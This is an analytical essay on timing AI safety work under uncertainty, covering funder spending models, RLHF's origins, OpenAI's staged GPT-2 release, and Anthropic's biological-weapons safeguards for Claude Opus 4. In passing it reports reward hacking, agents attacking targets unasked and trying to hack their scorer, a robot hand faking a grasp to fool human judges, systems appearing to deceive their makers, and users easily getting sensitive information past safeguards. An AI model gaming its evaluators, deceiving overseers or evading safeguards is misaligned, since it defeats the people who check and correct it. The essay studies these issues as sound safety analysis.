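Here r is the return on savings, x is the year's spending on research, and y is the year's spending on influence. The factor c falls as more people compete for the developers' attention. The last terms reduce the value of research by 3% each year, as it goes out of date, and the value of influence by 25%, so influence loses half its value in less than three years.

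The exponents represent diminishing returns. Doubling a year's research budget produces only 23% more research, since 2^0.3 = 1.23. A funder who spends eight units of money in one year gets 8^0.3, or about 1.9 units of research. A funder who spends one unit a year for eight years ends up with about seven units of research, even after some of it has gone out of date. On these assumptions, a funder can't make up for a late start just by spending more at the end.

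Research and influence combine into a level of preparedness, S, which determines the chance of success:

**chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(S − S₀)))**

The curve is S-shaped, with a 50% chance of success at S₀, and k sets how steeply it rises there. A little more preparation barely helps well below S₀, or well above it, where success is already likely. A computer then searches for the spending plan with the highest chance of success, averaged over the possible arrival dates. The table gives the average share of its capital that the funder should spend each year between 2022 and 2030.

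| Difficulty of making AGI safe | AGI expected by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% a year, and concluded that they should spend more. The bottom row shows that if the problem is hard and AGI is far off, the funder should save until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve. If the problem is hard but AGI is close, saving makes no sense because there will be no later opportunity to spend.

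The direction of this result is more credible than the percentages. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook admitted that he had thought about some of them for only five minutes. The modellers guessed that between 1% and 30% of the research on 2022's language models would still be useful if AGI came in 2050, and their 3% yearly decay corresponds to the optimistic end of that range. They also left out most research that the funder does not pay for, which they considered the model's biggest weakness. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* uses a different model and arrives at about 3% a year once AGI is expected within a few decades. Its figure is lower partly because it assigns some value to money left over after AGI arrives, whereas Cook and Corlouer assign it none.

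Events soon exposed another assumption. Cook and Corlouer estimated the wealth available to effective altruism, the movement to which most of these funders belonged, at $32.3 billion. Of this, $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The model had the savings growing smoothly, at first by 20% a year. FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after the model appeared, and most of that fortune vanished. A funder who waits keeps its options only if it also keeps its money. (Spending quickly was not entirely safe either, since the bankrupt company's administrators tried to recover some of the grants.)

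### What the early research produced

In June 2016 Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper turned vague fears about AI into five problems that engineers could study on existing systems, and illustrated them with a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, or cover up a mess instead of cleaning it. Covering up the mess is an example of reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

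Ten years later, reward hacking is a common problem. In a 2026 incident that Ball describes, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets without being asked to and tried to hack the program scoring them. The 2016 paper described this kind of failure correctly and gave researchers a common vocabulary for it. Its value lay mostly in what Ord calls course setting, because it did not solve the problem.

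The clearest technical success came a year later. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train a system to do things that people can recognise but cannot easily define, such as a backflip. A simulated robot tried random movements, and a person watched two short clips and chose the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score r that would predict these choices:

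**chance that the person prefers A to B = e^(r(A)) / (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B)))**

For example, if clip A scores one point more than clip B, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is 73%. The robot then practised to raise its score, the person judged new clips, and the cycle repeated. The robot learned the backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

OpenAI later applied the same method to language models, with people comparing written answers instead of clips. In 2022 its testers preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. ChatGPT followed that November, and the method became a standard part of making chatbots. Researchers had developed an important safety technique on toy robots five years before the product that made it famous, which is strong evidence that early work can be useful.

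The 2017 experiments also revealed a weakness that remains, which is that training on human judgement rewards whatever convinces the judge. One simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to have grasped the ball.

Theoretical research fared worse. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley studied how an ideal reasoner should make decisions, trust its own successors and assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved. Its researchers produced mathematical results, including a 2016 solution to the last of these problems. But companies then built AI by training huge neural networks on text, and nobody knew how to apply theorems about ideal reasoners to them, which is an example of the nearsightedness that Ord described. In 2020 MIRI reported that the main research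 programme it had started in 2017 had largely failed, and in 2024 it turned mainly to policy and public communication. Some of the theory may still prove useful if future systems reason more explicitly, and some of its concepts, such as an AI's willingness to let people correct it, are in common use.

Open Philanthropy also paid for research on the forecast itself. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for its staff used trends in computing power to estimate that transformative AI was more likely than not by about 2050. Two years later she moved her own estimate to about 2040. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) says he considers the team that did this work prescient for focusing early on whether AI would come soon and be dangerous. He led the team, so he is hardly neutral. Even so, a funder that learns early that its predicted dates are too late still has time to change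 its plans.

### What would have happened anyway

The effect of the early money is much harder to judge. Open Philanthropy announced its OpenAI grant less than three months before the paper on human preferences came out, so the grant can hardly have led to the paper. But Christiano and Amodei, who helped write it, were already advising Open Philanthropy, and nobody can measure how much those conversations affected their research or Open Philanthropy's grants.

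Other people might have developed the method anyway, since academics had published on learning from preferences since at least 2011 and any company that sells a chatbot needs it to follow instructions. If the 2017 research brought both the method and useful chatbots forward by two years, safety researchers got their tool sooner but gained no time to prepare. They may even have lost time, because ChatGPT's success drew a great deal of money into AI. Christiano replied to this criticism in 2023 that the acceleration had been modest and the research worthwhile. Someone who thinks the acceleration was large could reasonably conclude that the field's best-known success did more harm than good.

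In 2015 the Future of Life Institute chose 37 AI safety projects from nearly 300 applications, in a grant round that Open Philanthropy co-funded. Tracking the researchers who narrowly won against those who narrowly lost would show whether a grant kept people in the field. It would not show whether the field made AI safer, because safer AI would affect both groups alike.

### Research with eighteen months to pay off

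For years, the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team was to break neural networks into understandable parts and explain how those parts produce a network's behaviour. On 3 December 2026 Lindsey announced that the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within six to eighteen months.

One reason to study models' internal activity is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who monitor the written reasoning will miss more. Another is that investigators need to know why models misbehaved in real incidents. Explaining a network completely has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text has worked well enough for Anthropic to build monitors on it. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

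A shorter deadline is only part of the explanation. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) stressed that researchers can test practical work on today's models. He cited a case in which a simple adjustment to a model's internal activity worked better than more complex methods. Both teams might have changed course even if they had expected to have decades to work, because the ambitious programme was progressing slowly and the models had become much more worth studying.

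The choice of project depends heavily on when the dangerous capability is expected to arrive. Suppose the capability has the same chance of arriving each year if it has not already arrived, and a 50% chance of arriving within H years. A project that takes D years then has a 2^(−D/H) chance of finishing before the capability arrives.

| Lead time of the project | Even chance of arrival within 20 years | Within 10 years | Within 3 years |
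|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 95% | 90% | 71% |
| 5 years | 84% | 71% | 31% |
| 10 years | 71% | 50% | 10% |

If the capability has even odds of arriving within twenty years, a ten-year project needs to be only about a third more valuable than an eighteen-month one to be the better choice. If it has even odds of arriving within three years, the ten-year project needs to be seven times as valuable. A researcher can therefore be right to begin a long project in 2016 and right to stop it in 2026, without having learned anything bad about the project.

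The calculation undervalues long projects that produce useful results along the way. It also assumes that research will continue at its present pace, although AI may shorten lead times. The arrival date is also uncertain, so if every team picks only quick projects, nobody will be ready for a later arrival. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives the example of building a community of AI safety researchers in China, which would take a long time and would matter more if AI arrives late. People who postpone such work until they are sure they have enough time will have less time left to do it.

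Anthropic's team could change direction within a year because it already existed. A laboratory that began hiring its first interpretability researchers in December 2026 might spend much of the next eighteen months finding and training them. The years of work on complete explanations never yielded one, but they trained people to examine the inside of a network, which is roughly what Karnofsky hoped to get from projects that failed.

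## GPT-2 in 2019: a model withheld as a precaution

The cost of early safety research fell mainly on its funders, but OpenAI's decision to withhold a finished model in 2019 also burdened other researchers. On 14 February, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that continued whatever text a user typed in, but declined to publish the full version in case people misused it. Researchers in the field normally let anyone download their trained models. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, OpenAI's decision was the first known case of a major laboratory keeping AI work secret for safety reasons.

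GPT-2 learned to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. Given the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it continued the story for several paragraphs and invented a biologist from the University of La Paz, but it described the unicorns as having four horns. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that a good passage usually took a few tries. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half the attempts were reasonable. The model also made factual errors, sometimes describing fires burning under water.

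OpenAI listed misleading news, impersonation, abusive posts and spam as possible misuses, but a propagandist using GPT-2 would still have had to discard many bad passages. OpenAI withheld the model in anticipation of systems that could produce convincing text cheaply, in bulk and to order, an ability of which GPT-2 showed only early signs. GPT-2 worked much like its 2018 predecessor but was more than ten times as large and wrote far better, so a still larger model would probably improve again.

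In its announcement, OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". In May it settled on a staged release, publishing successively larger versions and studying the effects between releases. The sizes below are in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network.

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI had learned by then |
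|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | results of its own tests |
| May | 355 million | many others could already train a model of this size |
| August | 774 million | more than five groups had reproduced GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | the largest version was only slightly more convincing than the last |

### Nine months of evidence

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI and four partner institutions found between releases. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain had GPT-2 continue a New York Times article and picked out the most readable results. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers found these credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the newspaper. The researchers then replaced their own selection with an automatic filter, which is closer to how a spammer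 would work. Readers gave the three larger versions of GPT-2 average credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. Many noticed factual errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

The last doubling in size had added little, so OpenAI sensibly became more willing to release the largest version. But three scores were not enough to conclude that even larger models would hardly improve.

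A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and found it could then produce consistent propaganda for each ideology. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how easily software could recognise the model's output.

OpenAI built a detector that was right about 95% of the time, but most of the posts it flagged would be human-written if machine-written posts were rare. If one post in 100 comes from a machine and the detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly, then out of 10,000 posts it will flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and 495 human-written ones, so more than four flags in five will be false. Middlebury tested a different detector, which missed most of the synthetic propaganda but hardly ever flagged human writing. If it flagged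 even one or two posts in a hundred from the same group of accounts, an investigator would have good reason for suspicion.

OpenAI's staff also watched forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. They saw some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people with little technical skill, but nobody writing the software to do it, and the talk had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues think press coverage of the announcement prompted the talk, so OpenAI's warning may have given a few people the idea. Governments and organised criminals were much harder to watch, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with the model. The lack of visible misuse was therefore reassuring mainly about amateurs.

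By then other people could make their own GPT-2. The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, had estimated that this would cost about $100,000 and take at least a couple of months. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, welcomed the extra time but pointed out that a foreign government could easily afford this and small organisations could not. A student in Munich planned to publish a copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Two recent Brown University students published one in August, partly to show that it was possible. After that, withholding the original offered very little protection. OpenAI released it in November, partly because it wanted to complete its trial of a staged release.

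### Publicity stunt or rehearsal

Many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger to get attention. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, complained that journalists had tried the full model before independent researchers could, and that headlines about a robot apocalypse followed. OpenAI had published a list of dangers without properly assessing any of them. It had also called its decision "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security for keeping a flaw secret until the manufacturer has repaired it. The EFF objected that nobody could repair society's vulnerability to fake text in that way, and that OpenAI had given no date for releasing the model.

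Toby Shevlane's interviews with OpenAI staff suggest that the worry was real. In 2018, people who had seen the model's output urged the staff not to release it before the American elections that November. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane also quotes a senior employee who said that withholding the model was partly symbolic. So OpenAI did want attention, but at least partly to change how the field published its work. Shevlane thinks the charge of hype was hard to avoid, because a laboratory that warns of a dangerous new capability is also claiming to have developed it first, and researchers compete for that kind of credit.

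The complaint that withholding models harmed research was stronger. In a Verge article reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2019), Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed research at Nvidia, said that withholding expensive models put academics at a big disadvantage. Vanya Cohen, one of the two people who published the copy, argued that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed imitators, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for detecting the text they generated.

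In The Gradient's *OpenAI*, Hugh Zhang argued that secrecy was the wrong defence against deception. Stalin's censors could remove people from photographs because few viewers knew it was possible, whereas Photoshop has done limited damage because everybody has heard of it. Eric Zelikman replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* that people rely on written language far more than on pictures to communicate. A program could also fake a crowd of supporters for a cause, and readers who knew that some of the supporters were fake still couldn't tell which were real.

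The best defence of OpenAI's delay holds even if GPT-2 was not dangerous. OpenAI could release the model at any time but could not recall it once others had copied it. Delay therefore had option value, and it kept one model from the public for at most nine months. It also gave people practice, and Zelikman wanted the field to work out its rules on cases where mistakes did little harm. Shevlane's interviewee expected that new publishing habits would seem like "a big joke" in 2019 and be very important within five years. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that the field would need historical examples of handling high-stakes research and had to create them.

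OpenAI learned that each agreement to share the model took long negotiation, so it published a template for others to use. The Allen Institute for AI released its own text generator, Grover, in stages. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the delay achieved little because GPT-2 was so easy to copy, but that it might set a useful precedent. Lawfare approved of the limited sharing with trusted partners, because complete secrecy favours large institutions over small ones.

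OpenAI's secrecy outlasted its delay in releasing GPT-2. When the company announced GPT-4 in 2023, its 98-page report gave no details of the model's size, hardware or training data, citing both competition and safety. Schmidt (2023), in *Calling it shut on OpenAI*, took this as the end of the company's openness. The EFF had warned in 2019 that large laboratories might come to find withholding acceptable. Competition would probably have led OpenAI to withhold these details even without the GPT-2 episode, but that episode had made safety a familiar reason for doing so.

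### What later models did

OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, was over a hundred times larger. In 2020 the company kept it on its own servers and sold access, which let it cut off customers who abused it. Models of similar size that anyone could download followed about two years later. ChatGPT made fluent text generation available to the general public in November 2022.

Some of the harms OpenAI had listed later occurred. In February 2023 the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld temporarily stopped taking submissions because its editors were overwhelmed by machine-written stories. By 2024 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had counted more than a thousand unreliable sites written mostly by AI. The effect on politics is less clear. In May 2024 OpenAI said it had shut down five covert influence campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel that had used its models. It said none had gained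 much of an audience by using them.

The warning about GPT-2 itself was close to a false alarm. The trend behind the decision to withhold it was real, but the predicted capability took three or four more years to arrive, and the warning about elections remains largely unconfirmed.

### How many false alarms is one wolf worth?

People who think AI laboratories cry wolf often cite GPT-2. Katja Grace, who researches AI forecasts, thinks the accusation misuses the fable, because the boy lied, while people now apply the phrase to anyone whose honest alarm turns out to be false. She argues that if losing the flock is a hundred times as bad as running out to look, it is worth accepting up to 99 false alarms to stop one real attack. This is the cost-loss rule with a threshold of 1%.

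One reply to Grace is that the shepherd's neighbours run out too. They have fewer sheep at stake, and for them a wolf might be only ten times as bad as a wasted trip. Suppose one alarm in twenty is real and each trip counts as a loss of one unit.

| | Shepherd | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if a wolf attacks | 100 | 10 |
| Lowest chance of a wolf that justifies a trip | 1% | 10% |
| Most false alarms worth accepting for each wolf | 99 | 9 |
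| Cost of answering twenty alarms | 20 | 20 |
| Loss prevented | 100 | 10 |
| Net result | gain of 80 | loss of 10 |

The shepherd is right to call every time, and the neighbours are right to stay in bed. The flock will therefore die if the shepherd needs their help, even though nobody has miscalculated. The two sides together would still gain 70 if the neighbours came, so the shepherd could pay them 15 for their trouble and leave everyone better off. AI researchers were in the neighbours' position in 2019, because they gave up a useful tool to protect the public. Letting academics use the full model, as the EFF asked OpenAI to do, would have reduced their loss.

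Listeners also start to doubt the source. How fast they should do so depends on how high a risk they were warned of, as the blogger Scott Alexander shows in Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. Suppose a listener thinks two theories are equally likely, one giving a 2% chance of disaster at each step and the other giving none. After three safe steps, the listener should still think the first theory has a 48.5% chance of being true. If the first theory had instead given a 90% chance of disaster at each step, that figure would be about 0.1%.

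Even if each false alarm adds only a little doubt, the doubt accumulates. Suppose a villager facing the hundred-to-one ratio gives equal odds to two possibilities, that each of the shepherd's alarms has a 5% chance of being a wolf and that there are no wolves at all. The first alarm then has a 2.5% chance of being a wolf, which is enough to justify a trip. After 28 false alarms in a row, the chance falls below 1% and the villager should stay at home. Grace's 99 false alarms are therefore worth accepting only if the villagers have good reason to believe there are wolves.

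### Keeping score

Grace's remedy is to collect the predictions of people and movements and score them. Most warnings concern unlikely events, so even a good forecaster will usually see nothing happen, but someone who never gives a probability can use this to excuse any number of failed warnings. OpenAI gave no probability in 2019. If it had put the chance of a major disinformation campaign using GPT-2 at 5%, the following year, which passed without one, should have barely hurt its credibility, while a forecast of 80% would have hurt it badly.

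It takes many forecasts to judge whether a forecaster's probabilities are accurate. Someone who correctly gives 5% to each of twenty independent dangers still has a 36% chance of seeing none of them happen. With sixty dangers, that chance falls to about 5%, low enough that luck becomes an unlikely explanation. Nobody issues sixty warnings about catastrophic AI and then checks the results, so a forecaster's record on smaller questions has to serve as indirect evidence.

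Alexander adds that when a danger is growing, past false alarms do not show that it is absent. He gives the example of a doctor who warns a patient that 100 milligrams of an experimental drug may not be safe, then gives the same warning about 250 and 500 milligrams. The patient takes each dose and is fine, so he laughs at the next warning, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. Alexander was answering critics of SB 1047, a California AI bill, who pointed out that earlier, smaller models had proved harmless.

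He limits the argument to risks that keep rising until they are almost certain, as a drug's risk does when the dose increases. It does not justify a pundit's predicting a dictatorship before every election, because nothing makes that outcome more likely each time. The two sides disagree partly about whether AI risk rises in this way, although it is hard to believe that systems could keep improving forever without becoming able to do serious damage. Even if the risk does rise, the argument justifies checking each new model but does not show how much effort to put into the check. Staged release was an easy way to introduce more capable models gradually, provided that the harms of each model appeared before the next was released.

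When people act on a warning and no harm follows, the warning can look false even if it was right. Before 2000, programmers spent years repairing software that stored only the last two digits of the year. Little went wrong on 1 January, and many people decided that the danger had been imaginary. If OpenAI had never released the full version of GPT-2, it could have claimed that its caution had prevented harm. But it released the full model after nine months, and no flood of GPT-2 propaganda followed, so the delay had probably not been preventing one.

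## Biological-weapons safeguards switched on before the danger was confirmed

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 without having said beforehand what ability would make a model too dangerous to publish. In 2023, AI companies began writing down such conditions in advance. In May 2025, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on a new model, Claude Opus 4. Nobody had shown that the model would help people with little training make biological weapons, but Anthropic acted because it could no longer rule this out.

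### Promises that begin with "if"

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Holden Karnofsky (2024) explained the idea behind these policies, which he helped develop. (He is married to Anthropic's president and discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.) An if-then commitment ties a safeguard to a capability, called the tripwire. If a model reaches the tripwire, its developer must hold the model back until the safeguard is ready.

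In Karnofsky's main example, the tripwire is the ability to coach a determined person through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction. He imagines someone who has a college education but no relevant expertise, with perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. A model crosses the tripwire if its advice gives that person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. The developer must then make sure that users can't extract such advice even if they try hard, and that terrorists can't steal the model's weights, the parameters that would let them run it without protections.

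It is difficult to test whether a model has reached the capability threshold that would trigger the promised safeguards. Nobody can run the real experiment, because it would involve making a weapon. Researchers can give volunteers harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, but that takes months. In practice, companies have mostly asked models exam questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly is almost certainly far from the threshold, but one that does well may be close or still far away, since answering questions is much easier than coaching a beginner through months of work.

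Developers also need a margin, because they test only occasionally and the model keeps improving between tests. Anthropic's first policy, which Karnofsky quotes, required a test at every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training that counts both added computing and better algorithms. The tests were set to give a warning when effective compute was still about a factor of six below the tripwire. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the warning level at one test and has grown fourfold by the next, which leaves a factor of only 6/4 = 1.5. If effective compute grows fourfold in a year, the model reaches the tripwire about three and a half months later. Safeguards that take nine months to build would then be more than five months late, unless the developer paused or had started building before the warning. An if-then commitment lets a developer wait for evidence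 before switching a safeguard on, but the decision to start building it still depends on a forecast.

The scheme appeals because people who disagree about when the capability will arrive can accept the same promise. Let p be the chance that the capability arrives, C the cost of the safeguard, and B the loss it would prevent if the capability did arrive. The promise's expected cost is p × C and its expected benefit is p × B, so it is worth making whenever B is greater than C, whatever p is. If C is 10 and B is 50, someone who puts p at 90% expects to pay 9 and save 45, while a sceptic who puts it at 5% expects to pay 0.5 and save 2.5, so both should accept. They still have to agree on B and C, and the sceptic may object to paying for tests and preparations, which cost the same whether or not the capability arrives.

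In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Karnofsky reserves tripwires for risks of very large losses, such as a substantial chance of more than $10 billion in damage, where the safeguards are expensive or slow. If a safeguard is quick and cheap, he thinks a developer should install it as soon as the danger seems at all plausible.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's threshold for stricter safeguards was a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education with biological weapons. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, was far enough below that threshold to keep the ordinary safeguards, but it had improved on some biological tests. Anthropic then decided to have the stricter safeguards ready for its next top model, whether or not it had established a need for them. It wanted them working before they became necessary and expected to need practice,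 according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the tests, and some outside testers thought it was different in kind from any model they had tried. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that Anthropic's own trials with novices also showed notable gains in planning and contributed to the decision. Trials of this kind had typically involved only eight to ten people. Anthropic was still evaluating Opus 4 when it released the model, and said it might remove the new protections if the model turned out not to need them.

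The main protection is a set of filters, which are separate AI models that read users' requests and the answers as they appear, and block a narrow class of information about biological weapons. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways round the filters, and exempts some organisations after vetting them. More than 100 security measures protect the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, which makes the weights hard to steal unnoticed because the file is so large. The filters require a moderate amount of extra computing and sometimes block legitimate questions. Most of what they flag will be innocent, as with OpenAI's detector for GPT-2's writing.

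OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer. It applied its stricter biological safeguards even though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI had already said of an earlier product that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help.

### Two rules for an unclear result

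Both companies followed the rule of switching on safeguards unless tests ruled out the danger. The alternative is to wait until tests show the danger. The two rules lead to different decisions only when the test results are unclear.

Suppose tests leave 100 models in doubt, and 20 of them have the dangerous capability. A company that adds a safeguard only after the capability is confirmed will act too late on those 20, releasing them without it. A company that adds the safeguard unless the capability is ruled out will cover those 20, but will also have 80 false alarms, adding it to harmless models. By the cost-loss rule, the second company does better if safeguarding a model costs less than a fifth of the loss the safeguard would prevent on a dangerous one.

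Option value also favours the second company in this case. A company can stop paying much of the cost of a filter by switching it off, but it can't take back advice that somebody has already used.

Amazon's approach was closer to waiting for evidence of danger before acting. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts write attack plans with or without an unreleased model. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which writers had used the model. The researchers counted a gain as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for people who planned with the model from the start and for people who used it to improve a plan. The gain met this standard for radiological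 weapons but not for biological ones, so Amazon added safeguards and tested the model again before wider release.

Waiting for proof did no harm there because Amazon got its proof before releasing the model. Waiting fails when a test is too small to detect a real effect, or takes longer than a company is willing to delay. A company that follows "act unless ruled out" will eventually put safeguards on nearly everything it makes. Models now outscore experts on most biology exams, so the exams can no longer be used to rule out danger in any leading model, and Karnofsky doubts that anyone will ever be able to rule out a tripwire capability completely. Such broad use is tolerable if the safeguard is a filter, but if it were a halt to development, the halt would have no clear end. The case for the rule therefore weakens as the safeguard becomes more burdensome.

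### What happened when novices tried

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better test of the danger, run in the summer of 2025. Researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Opus 4, with the safety filters switched off. Participants worked alone on harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Earlier trials in real laboratories had involved ten people at most.

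The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted the result in a companion study.

| Share of people succeeding | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core tasks, forecast | 27% | 12% |
| **Core tasks, actual** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |
| Growing cells (one of the core tasks), actual | 68.8% | 55.3% |

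Four of the 77 people with AI finished, as did five of the 76 without it. AI users got further through the individual steps. The pooled estimate across all tasks was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model.

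AI made a far larger difference on computer-based problems. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult written and programming problems in biology, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and beat experts on three of the four sets of problems where a comparison was possible. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

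One explanation for the gap between results on screen and in the laboratory is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. If that were the only cause, better models would change little. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another when they reread the conversations and notebooks from the trial in November 2026. In one task, Hong and colleagues had counted 56 AI users as choosing the right materials. Many of the 56 had also ordered wrong materials, and only 29 ended up using the right materials with the right method. Twelve succeeded, which is 41% of the 29 but only 21% of the 56. Many of the others failed before their manual skill was tested, often after bad advice from a model.

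According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. Their analysis can't show how many more people would have succeeded with better advice, because those who chose correctly may also have been more skilled at the physical work. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also argue that a lack of laboratory experience is a weak barrier. The 2025 result is therefore good evidence about that year's models but rather poor evidence about later ones.

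### Was it a false alarm?

The trial used Opus 4 without the filters, so it comes close to a direct test of Anthropic's decision. It suggests that the model gave novices modest help at most. Only 5% of the AI users finished this simplified version of the work, with equipment and materials supplied, compared with the 10% in Karnofsky's example. But they had 156 hours, while his imaginary attacker has six months, and with so few successes the true rate could easily be above 10%. Anthropic had also never put a number on "significantly", so no result could have shown exactly whether the model met that standard.

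A larger trial could largely settle whether the safeguards were needed. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, researchers would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. They would also have to teach participants to use AI well, since 40% of the AI users in 2025 never showed a model a photograph of their work. If a trial with the models of mid-2025 found no worthwhile gain, Opus 4 did not need the safeguards. If a trial with current models also found none, the whole programme would start to look like a false alarm. If current models did help, Anthropic introduced the safeguards before they were needed.

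The absence of attacks shows very little. Few people attempt biological terrorism, so several quiet years were likely with or without the safeguards.

The decision was reasonable in May 2025, whatever a later trial finds. The specialists and forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, so a developer who shared their view had good reason to worry. Suppose the safeguards cost $100 million a year, including the inconvenience to users, and a catastrophe would cost $100 billion. The safeguards were then worth having if they cut the yearly chance of that catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The cost figure is only a guess, but the safeguards would have been a clear mistake only if they were many times more expensive or almost useless.

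The early safeguards may have been less useful than they looked. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the models' safeguards. But few of them used Opus 4, and its filters aim to block sustained help with a weapon, not every sensitive fact.

### Tripwires that move

Critics doubt that companies will keep such promises when they become expensive. Google's policy referred to "significantly enabling" a non-expert and OpenAI's to "meaningfully improved assistance", and a company can decide what these vague phrases mean after it has seen the results. Karnofsky proposes naming in advance the hardest test that anyone could practically run, such as having an AI coach an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. If a model passes, the developer should assume that it has the capability.

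The 2025 trial was close to such a test, and it showed how slow one can be. It cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. One of METR's researchers helped lead the trial. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. The researcher proposes large trials every six months, with quick exams in between, but only for models whose safeguards the developer can still tighten after release. Companies should also build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since the filters probably took months to develop.

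Critics also complain that people redefine a tripwire when a model reaches it. Some therefore propose retroactive if-then commitments, under which companies would now keep the promises a sensible person would have made in 2020. Such a person might have said that developers should stop if an AI system appeared to deceive its makers. Systems have since appeared to do this, and development has continued.

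The argument is right that people tend to explain away each milestone, but it is too easy to invent the promise afterwards. A person in 2020 might also have chosen a tripwire that proved harmless, as OpenAI nearly did with fluent text in 2019. Companies should be free to correct a bad tripwire, but the correction deserves more trust if they make it before testing the model, publish their reasons, and let outsiders judge it. Anthropic drew suspicion on the day it released Opus 4, when someone published an online post titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. The suspicion grew in February 2026, when the company dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

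The RAND researchers' caution that crossing a threshold has rarely changed policy applies less well to May 2025. Anthropic had a written rule for handling an unclear result, and followed it. But the filters were ready and fairly cheap, and the release went ahead. The episode shows that a company will honour an if-then commitment when it has little to lose by doing so. Karnofsky himself does not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large profits, and thinks regulation will eventually have to replace them.

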